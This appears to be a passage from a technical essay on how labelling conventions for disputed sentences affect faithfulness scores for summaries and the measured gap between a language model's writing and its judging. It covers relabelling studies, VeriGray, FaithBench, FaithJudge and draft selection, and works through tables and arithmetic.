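All three studies looked for wrong labels only where at least one model disagreed with the existing label. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, this meant that every correction changed a label to match the ensemble's, so the ensemble's accuracy could not fall. It rose by exactly the share of labels found to be wrong. The gains are real if the corrections are right, but the method could not have found wrong labels that the ensemble agreed with.

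Such shared errors could inflate measured accuracy. In QAGS, both of Atasoy's models agreed with the original label on 194 of the 235 summaries, and nobody reviewed those. If 5% of the 194 labels were wrong, Gemini would have about ten more errors and its accuracy would be about 92% instead of 96%. Seo and colleagues also left most of their items unchecked, although they report that preliminary checks found few problems among them. Re-checking a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed would give a better estimate of how common these errors are.

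Reviewers may also have trusted the models too much. Nahum's reviewers did not see the models' answers, but Seo's read a model's reasoning, and Atasoy's saw the original label and both models' explanations. A confident but wrong explanation may have swayed some of Seo's and Atasoy's reviewers, as it did the workers in the case of Hope's curse.

The two studies also corrected labels in mostly opposite directions. Seo and colleagues corrected 117 labels, at least 69 of them from unfaithful to faithful. Atasoy and colleagues changed 22 labels in QAGS, 16 of them from faithful to unfaithful. The contrast remains among summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles alone. Seo's sample of these began with 47 faithful and 47 unfaithful summaries and ended with 62 faithful, 21 unfaithful and 12 ambiguous, though the published final counts add up to 95, one more than the sample contained.

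Sampling could explain part of this. Only about 10% of the summaries in the collection that supplied Seo's news summaries were labelled "unfaithful", and the researchers drew equal numbers of each kind. When errors are rare, a larger share of the "unfaithful" labels will be false alarms, as in the example of the 18 summaries above. About half of the QAGS summaries were unfaithful to begin with, so annotators' mistakes there should have been more evenly divided between the two labels.

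The reviewers probably also followed different conventions. The models that selected Seo's items had instructions to accept anything the document strongly implied. Atasoy's models had to look for information that the article didn't support. The reviewers chose "unfaithful" in 34 of the 41 QAGS cases.

This preference helped the stricter detector. The reviewers agreed with Gemini in all six cases where it alone had rejected a QAGS summary, and with GPT-5 Mini in none of the 11 cases where it alone had accepted one. Gemini's gain was twice as large as GPT-5 Mini's, and reviewers more willing to accept inferences might have narrowed or reversed the difference.

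The blind review in the Nahum study does not settle whether the original labels were wrong, either. Annotators had originally labelled about 89% of the MNBM summaries unfaithful. If the sample of 160 had the same mix, at least ten of its 27 corrections changed a label from unfaithful to faithful. Some of those original labels may have been mistakes, but others may have been correct under a rule against all outside information.

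### Removing ambiguous sentences

Koupaee and colleagues removed the 131 meeting-summary sentences that their linguists had marked ambiguous, without changing any labels. Every detector they tested then agreed more closely with the annotators.

This result doesn't prove that ambiguity caused the earlier disagreement. Many of the removed sentences were hard to check rather than open to two labels, and removing the hardest questions from any test raises scores. A fairer comparison would also remove 131 sentences that were equally hard but had only one defensible label.

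Filtering a new benchmark in this way would be expensive, so the researchers tried to automate it with a debate between four copies of a language model. Two start with the position that the summary is faithful and two with the position that it isn't. They argue for up to three rounds, and if they still disagree, other copies decide. A final model then reads the arguments and marks the sentence ambiguous if it finds sound ones on both sides.

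| Method of finding ambiguous sentences | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask 41 times and look for an even split | 52.0% |
| Give the model a list of types of ambiguity | 59.3% |
| See whether all the debaters keep their first position | 66.1% |
| Read the debaters' arguments | 71.4% |

Even the best method would be a poor filter for ambiguous sentences. If it classified 71.4% of both the ambiguous and the clear sentences correctly, it would remove 94 of the 131 ambiguous sentences and 183 of the 639 clear ones, so two thirds of the sentences it discarded would have had good labels.

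The debate also made the detector stricter. On whole meeting summaries, the model working alone missed 57% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly rejected 7% of faithful ones. With the debate, it missed 27% and wrongly rejected 25%. Balanced accuracy rose from 68.2% to 75.1%, but someone who mostly wanted to avoid false alarms would have preferred the model working alone.

### Errors that remain on clear cases

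The 2025 VeriGray results of Ding and colleagues exclude disputed sentences, so they can be used to test whether such sentences are the main reason for detectors' low scores. If they are, detectors should do very well on the remaining sentences.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught | Share of flagged sentences that were unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
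| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Lynx 70B | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% |

Even the best of these detectors missed more than a quarter of the clear errors. DeepSeek-V3 was usually right when it flagged a sentence but caught only about a fifth of the errors. So a large share of the detectors' mistakes on this benchmark did not involve disputed cases.

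The benchmark is harder than everyday summaries because its source texts come from FaithBench, but GPT-5 had a small advantage because it was one of five models that Ding and colleagues used to find possible labelling errors. The annotators rechecked sentences where GPT-5 disagreed with them, while errors that it shared with the annotators and the other models went unnoticed.

Newer models may well do better on clear errors. Valjakka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, but they used short answers to questions rather than summaries, so their results can't be compared with these.

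Putting the Out-Dependent sentences back would affect detectors differently. Ding and colleagues found that language models mostly labelled these sentences faithful, even though the prompt defined a separate category for them. Suppose a dataset has 1,500 faithful sentences, 300 unfaithful and 180 Out-Dependent, which is close to VeriGray's counts. Suppose also that two detectors both perform like GPT-5 on the clear sentences, but one labels 70% of the Out-Dependent sentences faithful and the other labels 70% of them unfaithful.

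| Convention | Detector that accepts 70% | Detector that rejects 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Lenient | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| Strict | 74.8% | 82.3% |

The strict convention lowers the first detector's balanced accuracy by almost eight points, while the lenient one lowers the second's by only about three. The drops differ because unfaithful sentences are much rarer than faithful ones. Adding 180 disputed sentences to the 300 unfaithful ones can change recall a great deal, but adding them to the 1,500 faithful ones has little effect on specificity.

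Users who can check some sentences by hand could instead trust only the sentences that a detector calls Explicitly-Supported and read the rest themselves. When Ding and colleagues examined this approach using GPT-5 and the web pages, the label covered over 60% of the sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. The rest included most of the disputed sentences.

### Ranking sentences by faithfulness

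Ding and colleagues also designed a score that keeps the disputed sentences without calling them faithful or unfaithful. They put the labels in order, from Contradicting at the bottom through Fabricated, Ambiguous, Out-Dependent and Implicitly-Supported to Explicitly-Supported at the top. The score, called ranking loss, considers every pair of sentences with different labels:

ranking loss = (pairs in the wrong order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs with different labels

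A pair is in the wrong order if the detector passes the less faithful sentence and rejects the more faithful one, and tied if it gives both the same verdict. Lower scores are better, and a detector that passed everything would score 50%.

A detector with only two verdicts can't reach a ranking loss of zero, because there are six labels and some sentences with different labels must get the same verdict. If it correctly passes both an Explicitly-Supported sentence and an Implicitly-Supported one, for example, the pair is tied, which counts as half an error. With VeriGray's rounded label shares, a detector that passed all sentences in the two supported classes and rejected the rest would have a ranking loss of about 17%. GPT-5's loss was 32.1%, roughly halfway between that detector's loss and the loss of one that passed everything.

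The measure can also reward a detector for being too strict. A detector that passed only Explicitly-Supported sentences would reject every sentence that readers had to deduce from the source, yet its ranking loss would be only about 9%, because over 80% of the pairs include an Explicitly-Supported sentence. Language models could avoid many of the ties by predicting all the labels, as GPT-5 did, but the researchers reduced its predictions to two verdicts before calculating the loss.

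The labels are ordered by convention, with true statements from outside the source ranked above inventions but below deductions from the source. Many people would accept that order, but someone who trusts an encyclopaedia more than an annotator's reasoning might not.

### Learning from annotated examples

Detectors can also learn a benchmark's labelling convention from examples. To judge a summary, FaithJudge, a 2025 method by Tamber and colleagues, gives a language model nine annotated summaries of the same article. With o3-mini as the judge, it reached 84.0% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best detector without these examples.

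The 84.0% score excludes 151 disputed summaries, of which 84 were benign and 67 questionable. Tamber and colleagues published the judge's verdicts on those, so we can calculate how other labelling rules would have changed the score.

| Treatment of disputed summaries | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 81.3% | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| All count as unfaithful | 72.0% | 86.7% | 79.4% |
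| Only questionable ones count as unfaithful | 77.8% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| All count as faithful | 81.3% | 72.0% | 76.7% |

Excluding the disputed fifth of the summaries raises balanced accuracy by five to seven points. The advantage over detectors given no examples remains large, but it could come from better detection or from matching what these particular annotators tended to reject.

The judge doesn't seem to have learned the annotators' categories very well. When it could choose between consistent, benign and unwanted, it labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries correctly, although the examples included benign additions that annotators had marked. It labelled 51 of the others consistent and 23 unwanted.

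Examples from the same article can help more directly. If annotators have marked three models' summaries for misreading the same sentence, the judge only has to notice when a fourth summary repeats the mistake. Adding examples made the judge catch considerably more unfaithful summaries, while its specificity fell only slightly. If the judge had simply become stricter, it would probably have rejected many more faithful summaries too.

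Seo and colleagues' stricter prompt used nine examples unrelated to the test documents. It raised o1's macro F1 on ClearFacts from 85.4 to 88.7 and lowered the share of GrayFacts items that o1 accepted from 86% to 60%. The prompt therefore made o1 somewhat better at clear cases but changed its treatment of disputed cases much more.

The two studies used different models and items, but the comparison suggests that much of FaithJudge's 15-point advantage comes from seeing annotated summaries of the same article. To test this, researchers could give the judge nine annotated summaries of other FaithBench articles. These would show the judge the annotators' convention without revealing where summaries of the current article go wrong.

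The 84.0% may not be a good estimate of everyday accuracy, because FaithJudge relies on summaries that people have already annotated. It works well for its intended purpose, which is comparing new models on articles that have these annotations, but someone checking a summary of this morning's meeting has no annotated summaries to give it.

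## How labelling rules change the gap between writing and judging

One way to compare how well a model writes with how well it judges is to subtract one score from the other. Let W be the share of the model's own sentences that annotators label faithful, and J the model's balanced accuracy as a detector. If both scores follow the same labelling convention c, then

gap(c) = J(c) − W(c)

A positive gap suggests that the model judges better than it writes, and a negative gap suggests the opposite.

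It is easy to mix conventions by accident. GPT-5's writing score on VeriGray is 94% if disputed sentences count as faithful, but its judging score of 82.5% comes from a detection test from which Ding and colleagues excluded them. Subtracting the writing score from the judging score therefore gives a gap of −11.5 points that mixes two conventions. Excluding the disputed 16% of GPT-5's sentences from the writing score as well gives 78 out of 84, or 92.9%, and a gap of −10.4 points.

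### Two scores in different units

Even under one convention, a gap of zero doesn't mean that a model is equally good at writing and judging, because the two scores are percentages of different things. Tossing a coin gives a judging score of 50%, but a model with a writing score of 50% gets half its sentences wrong. Tamber and colleagues point out that copying parts of the article avoids hallucinations. A program that only copies could therefore get a perfect writing score, and its gap could hardly be positive however well it judged.

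The gap also depends on whether the scores are for sentences or whole summaries. Suppose 6% of a model's sentences are wrong and none are disputed. Suppose also that, as a detector, the model catches 71% of wrong sentences and flags 6% of correct ones. For sentences, its writing score is 94%, its judging score is 82.5% and its gap is −11.5 points.

We can now group the sentences into summaries of five and have the model reject any summary in which it flags a sentence. If errors are independent, the writing score falls to 73.4%, because all five sentences have to be right. The judging score falls much less, to 76.3%. False alarms add up over five sentences, but the detector also has more chances to flag something in a bad summary. The gap changes sign, to +2.9, even though the model, the sentences and their labels are the same.

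### One hundred sentences under three conventions

A hypothetical example shows what disputed sentences add to this. A model writes 100 sentences, of which 75 are clearly faithful, 10 are disputed and 15 are clearly unfaithful. When judging, it flags 70% of the clearly unfaithful sentences and 3% of the clearly faithful ones. The table gives its scores if it flags 80% of the disputed sentences and if it flags only 20%.

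| Disputed sentences flagged | Convention | Recall | Specificity | Judging score | Writing score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Lenient | 70.0% | 87.9% | 79.0% | 85.0% | −6.0 |
| 80% | Strict | 74.0% | 97.0% | 85.5% | 75.0% | +10.5 |
| 80% | Excluding | 70.0% | 97.0% | 83.5% | 83.3% | +0.2 |
| 20% | Lenient | 70.0% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 85.0% | −2.5 |
| 20% | Strict | 50.0% | 97.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | −1.5 |
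| 20% | Excluding | 70.0% | 97.0% | 83.5% | 83.3% | +0.2 |

With the same sentences and verdicts, the first three rows could lead someone to report that the model judges worse than it writes, much better than it writes, or about equally well.

Moving from the strict to the lenient convention always raises the writing score, because it turns ten sentences from failures into passes. The judging score falls from 85.5% to 79.0% for the detector that flags most disputed sentences, but rises from 73.5% to 82.5% for the one that passes most of them.

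The size of the change follows from the counts. Let f, d and u be the shares of clearly faithful, disputed and clearly unfaithful sentences, and let m, k and h be the shares of each group that the detector flags. Then

J(lenient) − J(strict) = ½ × [d(h − k)/(u + d) − d(k − m)/(f + d)]

The first term is the change in recall when the disputed sentences leave the unfaithful group, and the second is the loss of specificity when they join the faithful group. The choice of convention affects recall more here because the disputed sentences make up 40% of the unfaithful group under the strict convention but only 12% of the faithful group under the lenient one.

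With these counts, a detector that flags about 55% of the disputed sentences gets the same judging score under both conventions. The gap stays the same if the detector flags about 16%, because switching from the strict to the lenient convention then raises the judging and writing scores by the same ten points. If it flagged all the disputed sentences, the gap would be +14.5 points under the strict convention and −7.2 under the lenient one.

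### A model that follows one rule in both roles

In practice, the share of disputed sentences that the detector flags is probably related to how the model writes, though we have treated the two as unrelated so far. A model that counts "The mayor of the French city opened the bridge" as an acceptable summary will write such sentences and pass them when it checks its own work.

Suppose the model in the example treats its disputed sentences like faithful ones and flags only 3% of them. Under the lenient convention, its judging score is 83.5% and its writing score is 85%, a gap of −1.5 points. Under the strict convention, the scores are 70.1% and 75%, a gap of −4.9 points. The strict convention counts the same decision as an error twice, first when the model writes a disputed sentence and again when it fails to flag that sentence.

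Under strict labels, the model misses 57% of the sentences labelled unfaithful, compared with 30% under the lenient convention. Most of the additional misses are sentences it wrote by following a rule that many readers share, so an observer using strict labels would overestimate how many of its own errors the model fails to recognize. The judging score falls by more than 13 points, but the gap changes by only 3.4 points because the writing score falls too.

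This case is probably closer to real models than the one where the detector flags 80%. On VeriGray, language models mostly passed sentences that depended on outside knowledge, and GPT-5 also wrote many such sentences.

Models also have trouble recognizing their own clear errors. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) tested whether models scored a correct summary higher than an inconsistent one written by a model. They were least accurate when they had written the inconsistent summary themselves. The paper calls this expected, since a model should give high scores to text it generates. Those models are old, and scoring a text is different from answering a question about it. Still, the result is a reason to test a model's judging on its own sentences, because a test on other models' sentences may overstate how well it judges its own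 work.

### What published scores show

We know of no study that relabels a model's sentences under several conventions and then remeasures both its writing and its judging. The nearest published figures are for GPT-4o on FaithBench. If questionable summaries count as unfaithful and benign ones as faithful, its writing score is 47.5%. Bao and colleagues measured a judging score of 56.3%, for a gap of +8.8 points. If both groups are excluded, the writing score is 46.7%. Tamber and colleagues also excluded both groups and measured a judging score of 62.5% with a prompt from the same source, for a gap of +15.8 points.

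The convention may not explain all of that seven-point difference. The later test used 75 articles instead of 66, and it gave each summary the worst label chosen by a majority of annotators rather than by any one annotator. GPT-4o was also one of the detectors used to choose FaithBench's difficult articles, which lowers its judging score.

When a language model scores the writing, the labelling rule is whatever that model counts as an error. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), two models checked the same 1,000 summaries. GPT-5.2 found no hallucinations in any of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found hallucinations in 25.5%, so the writing score is 100% or 74.5% depending on the judge. A human check found that GPT-5.2 gave high marks even to summaries with minor inconsistencies, so at least some of the difference came from real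 errors. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which tested short highlights of hotel descriptions and reviews, also found that some judging models consistently mark too many errors and others too few.

Tamber and colleagues had three models each write 511 responses, including summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses based on structured data. Each model then judged its own responses and those of the other two. Separately, the researchers compared the models' judgments with human labels on four test sets. The table gives each model's average balanced accuracy across those test sets, followed by its writing score from each judge.

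| Model | Judging score | Writing score from o3-mini | Writing score from Gemini 2.0 Flash | Writing score from Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 87.5% | 94.3% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.6% | 89.8% | 93.9% | 86.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% | 78.5% |

The three judging scores are within three points of one another, but Llama 4 Maverick rejected 275 responses in total and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 132. The gap for o3-mini is −11.1 when Gemini scores its writing, +1.6 when Llama does, and −4.2 when o3-mini scores its own. All three judges ranked Llama's writing last, so they agreed more about the order of the writers than about their error rates.

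These gaps combine human labels for judging with automatic labels for writing, so they don't strictly follow the formula. Anyone who takes one score from a leaderboard and the other from a detection benchmark is making the same kind of comparison.

### The argument that reported gaps are artefacts

These results suggest an argument against taking any reported gap at face value:

Premise 1: Disputed cases are about as numerous as the reported gap is large.

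Premise 2: Changing the labelling convention moves the writing score and the judging score by different amounts.

Premise 3: Studies rarely state which convention they used.

Conclusion: A reported gap may reflect the labelling convention instead of a difference between the model's abilities.

The first premise is true of the benchmarks discussed here. About a tenth of VeriGray's sentences are disputed, as are 16% of GPT-5's and a fifth of the FaithBench summaries that Tamber and colleagues used. The gaps calculated above are mostly smaller than 16 points. But the number of disputed cases only limits how large the effect can be. In the constructed example, switching between the strict and lenient conventions changes the gap by 16.5 points if the detector flags 80% of the ten disputed sentences, and by one point if it flags 20%. To estimate the effect, a reader has to know how the detector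 classifies disputed cases, and a study that excludes those cases from its scores may not report this.

The second premise is arithmetic, although there are exceptions, such as the detector that flags 16% of the disputed sentences.

Some evidence supports the third premise. Ding and colleagues reviewed ten earlier benchmarks and found only two that accounted for disputes over outside knowledge, one of which defined its categories vaguely. They report that annotation guidelines often don't say how much common sense or outside knowledge a checker may use. This is becoming less true, since several recent benchmarks exclude disputed cases and say so. If a benchmark publishes its individual labels, researchers can also recover an unstated convention by checking how annotators treated true additions.

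The conclusion is only that a gap may be an artefact. To be shown to be one, a gap would have to disappear when the disputed cases are removed, and GPT-5's does not. Its gap on clear cases is −10.4, and it missed 29% of the clearly unfaithful sentences in VeriGray, which are misses however the disputed cases are labelled.

We can also estimate how GPT-5's gap would change if we put the disputed sentences back. For the table, we assume that GPT-5 would judge its own clear sentences as accurately as it judged the test sentences, which came from several models. It would then correctly label 71% of the unfaithful ones and 94% of the faithful ones.

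| Disputed sentences that GPT-5 flags | Lenient | Strict | Excluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −13.5 | −10.4 | −10.4 |
| 70% | −16.9 | +4.1 | −10.4 |

The first row is closer to how language models behaved on VeriGray. The gap in that row is negative under every convention, so the argument fails for GPT-5 unless the model is much stricter than the other evidence suggests. This doesn't establish that GPT-5 judges worse than it writes, because the two scores are in different units.

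*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to explain what was wrong with summary sentences that annotators had rejected. When the models were told which sentences these were, GPT-4o described the same error as the annotators in 95.1% of cases and Claude in 98.5%. When they had to rely on an automatic detector's verdicts, the figures fell to 67.1% and 68.3%, mostly because the detector had found no error. The models could therefore usually identify what the annotators objected to, and may not have counted it as an error. But a reader who knows that a sentence contains a mistake also looks harder for it, so oversight could explain the same result.

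### Facts with one right answer

A gap between writing and judging can also appear when the labels aren't in dispute. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them, and verification also survived later training on unrelated material better than production did. Each fact had one right answer, so disputed labels can't explain these gaps. The result doesn't transfer directly to summaries, however, because a summarizer has the source and doesn't need to recall the facts.

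Their definition deals with the problem of units. Let A be the share of correct statements that a model accepts, R the share of incorrect statements that it rejects, and α the share of statements that are incorrect. The verification score is

V = (1 − α)A + αR

When α is 0.5, V is balanced accuracy. Always giving the more common verdict scores the larger of α and 1 − α. Davidson and colleagues subtract this score from V to measure how much verification improves on guessing.

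Correcting for guessing can reverse the gap between generation and verification. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy in verification was 84%, for a raw gap of +34 points over generation. Subtracting the 50 points that guessing would earn leaves verification at 34, below the 50 for generation.

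A second version of the definition sets α to the model's own error rate and subtracts its generation score from V. This puts both scores on one scale, and a model that accepts everything it writes has a gap of zero. For the 100 sentences above, the gap is the number of unfaithful sentences the model flags minus the number of faithful sentences it flags. The result still depends heavily on the labelling convention. For the detector that flags 80% of the disputed sentences, the gap is about +0.3 under the lenient convention, +16.3 under the strict one and +9.2 under the excluding one.

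### Choosing between two summaries

Researchers can avoid many labelling disputes by showing a model two summaries of the same source, only one of which contains a clear error, and asking which is more faithful. Neither a strict nor a lenient judge has a reason to prefer the summary with the error.

If a detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts and guesses when both summaries get the same one, its expected accuracy is ½(1 + h − m), which is also its balanced accuracy on clear cases. The detector in the constructed example would choose correctly 83.5% of the time, regardless of how many disputed sentences it flags.

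The rule for ties matters more. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) used 373 pairs of sentences about news articles and counted a tie, where ChatGPT called both sentences consistent or both inconsistent, as a failure. Under that rule, the detector in the example would score only 67.9%. Ties are common when a model judges each option separately. Davidson and colleagues calculate from GPT-5.4's figures for basketball scores that, given a right and a wrong score, it would accept both 10% of the time and reject both 17.6% of the time.

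Wan and colleagues compared labelling with choosing. Models first labelled single sentences from summaries of interviews (MediaSum) and meetings (MeetingBank). They then had to pick the one faithful summary from a set of three, four or five.

| Source and model | Labelling sentences | Choosing from three | Choosing from four | Choosing from five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSum, GPT-4o | 72.1% | 73.1% | 38.5% | 53.8% |
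| MediaSum, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7% | 84.6% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| MeetingBank, GPT-4o | 76.5% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 53.1% |
| MeetingBank, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.7% | 78.1% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% |

After allowing for guessing, Claude was better at choosing from three summaries than at labelling sentences, but GPT-4o was not consistently better at either task. The percentages are consistent with about 30 sets of summaries of each size, so one set changes a score by three or four points. That may be why GPT-4o did better when choosing from five MediaSum summaries than from four.

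These sets also depend partly on the labelling convention. The researchers used every case in which annotators had accepted only one of five summaries, without checking that the other four contained clear errors. A lenient model could reasonably prefer a summary that annotators had rejected because it added something true. The opposite problem arises if the accepted summary contains a disputed statement. The detector that flags 80% of disputed sentences would choose a disputed sentence over a clearly wrong one only 45% of the time.

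Paired choice also measures only judging. It has no matching score for writing, so it can't provide a gap by itself.

### Letting a model pick its best draft

Researchers can instead measure a model's judging by how much it improves the model's writing. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues used this method at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Their models summarized one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and estimated the probability that a summary contained a flaw. A model wrote two drafts and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. They measured the gap between writing and judging as the improvement over an ordinary draft.

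The researchers gave two reasons for preferring this measure to accuracy. It compares answers to the same question, so a model gets no credit for identifying hard questions. It also doesn't require a cut-off that suits models with very different error rates. If labellers compare the chosen draft with the first one and ties count as half a win, choosing at random gives a win rate of 50%. Choosing perfectly gives 75%, because the first draft is the better one half the time, and choosing it produces a tie.

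Saunders and colleagues found positive gaps for all models that could do the task at all. Any judge better than chance will improve the choice on average, so a positive gap of this kind shows that the model's judgement is useful, but not that the model judges better than it writes.

Under their very strict labelling rule, a summary counted as flawless only if the labeller had no criticism of it, whether for false statements, omissions or poor wording. For example, labellers accepted "'principals' should be 'principles'" as a helpful criticism. The share of model-written summaries labelled flawless fell from 46% when labellers worked alone to 22% when they could see criticisms suggested by a model, although the summaries came from the same model. Some of the additional criticisms identified real errors, but the researchers describe others as nit-picky.

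The researchers did not resolve disagreements between labellers. When labellers compared two summaries or two criticisms, they agreed about 75% of the time, a kappa of about 0.5 if chance agreement is 50%. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had treated the combined opinion of five people as the truth, but they stopped because it took too much work for small effects. The paper lists the lack of a reliable ground truth as a limitation, and notes that a summary nobody can criticize may be impossible unless someone decides how to settle disagreements.

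The constructed example shows how much the gain from choosing between drafts depends on the labelling convention. Suppose the model writes two versions of each sentence, and the quality of one doesn't depend on the quality of the other. It keeps the version it doesn't flag, or picks at random if it flags both or neither. The table shows how many percentage points this adds to its writing score.

| Disputed sentences flagged | Lenient | Strict | Excluding |
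|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +7.4 | +13.3 | +8.7 |
| 20% | +8.3 | +8.8 | +9.3 |
| 3% | +8.5 | +7.5 | +9.4 |

The gain is positive in every cell. For the detector that flags 80% of the disputed sentences, the gain varies by about 6 points, while the gap between the two scores varies by 16.5. Real gains would probably be smaller, because two drafts by one model often contain the same misreading of the source.

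False alarms also count for less under this measure. With the rates assumed earlier, GPT-5 would flag slightly more of its clear sentences wrongly than rightly, so accepting them all would be slightly more accurate. Yet choosing between two versions would still raise its writing score on clear sentences from 92.9% to 97.2%, because a false alarm does little harm if the other version is also good.

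Human ratings suggest that choosing among several drafts gives a modest gain in practice. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), it raised faithfulness from 0.642 to 0.673, and combining it with training on preferences between summaries raised faithfulness to 0.724. Such a gain measures a model's own judgement only if the model that wrote the drafts also chooses among them.

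Choosing drafts also changes how many disputed sentences readers see. In the constructed example, a model that flags 80% of these sentences would cut their share from 10% to about 4%, removing most of the background that its summaries add. A model that flags only 3% would keep that background, and the share would rise to 11%. Whether removing the background improves a summary depends on what the reader wanted.
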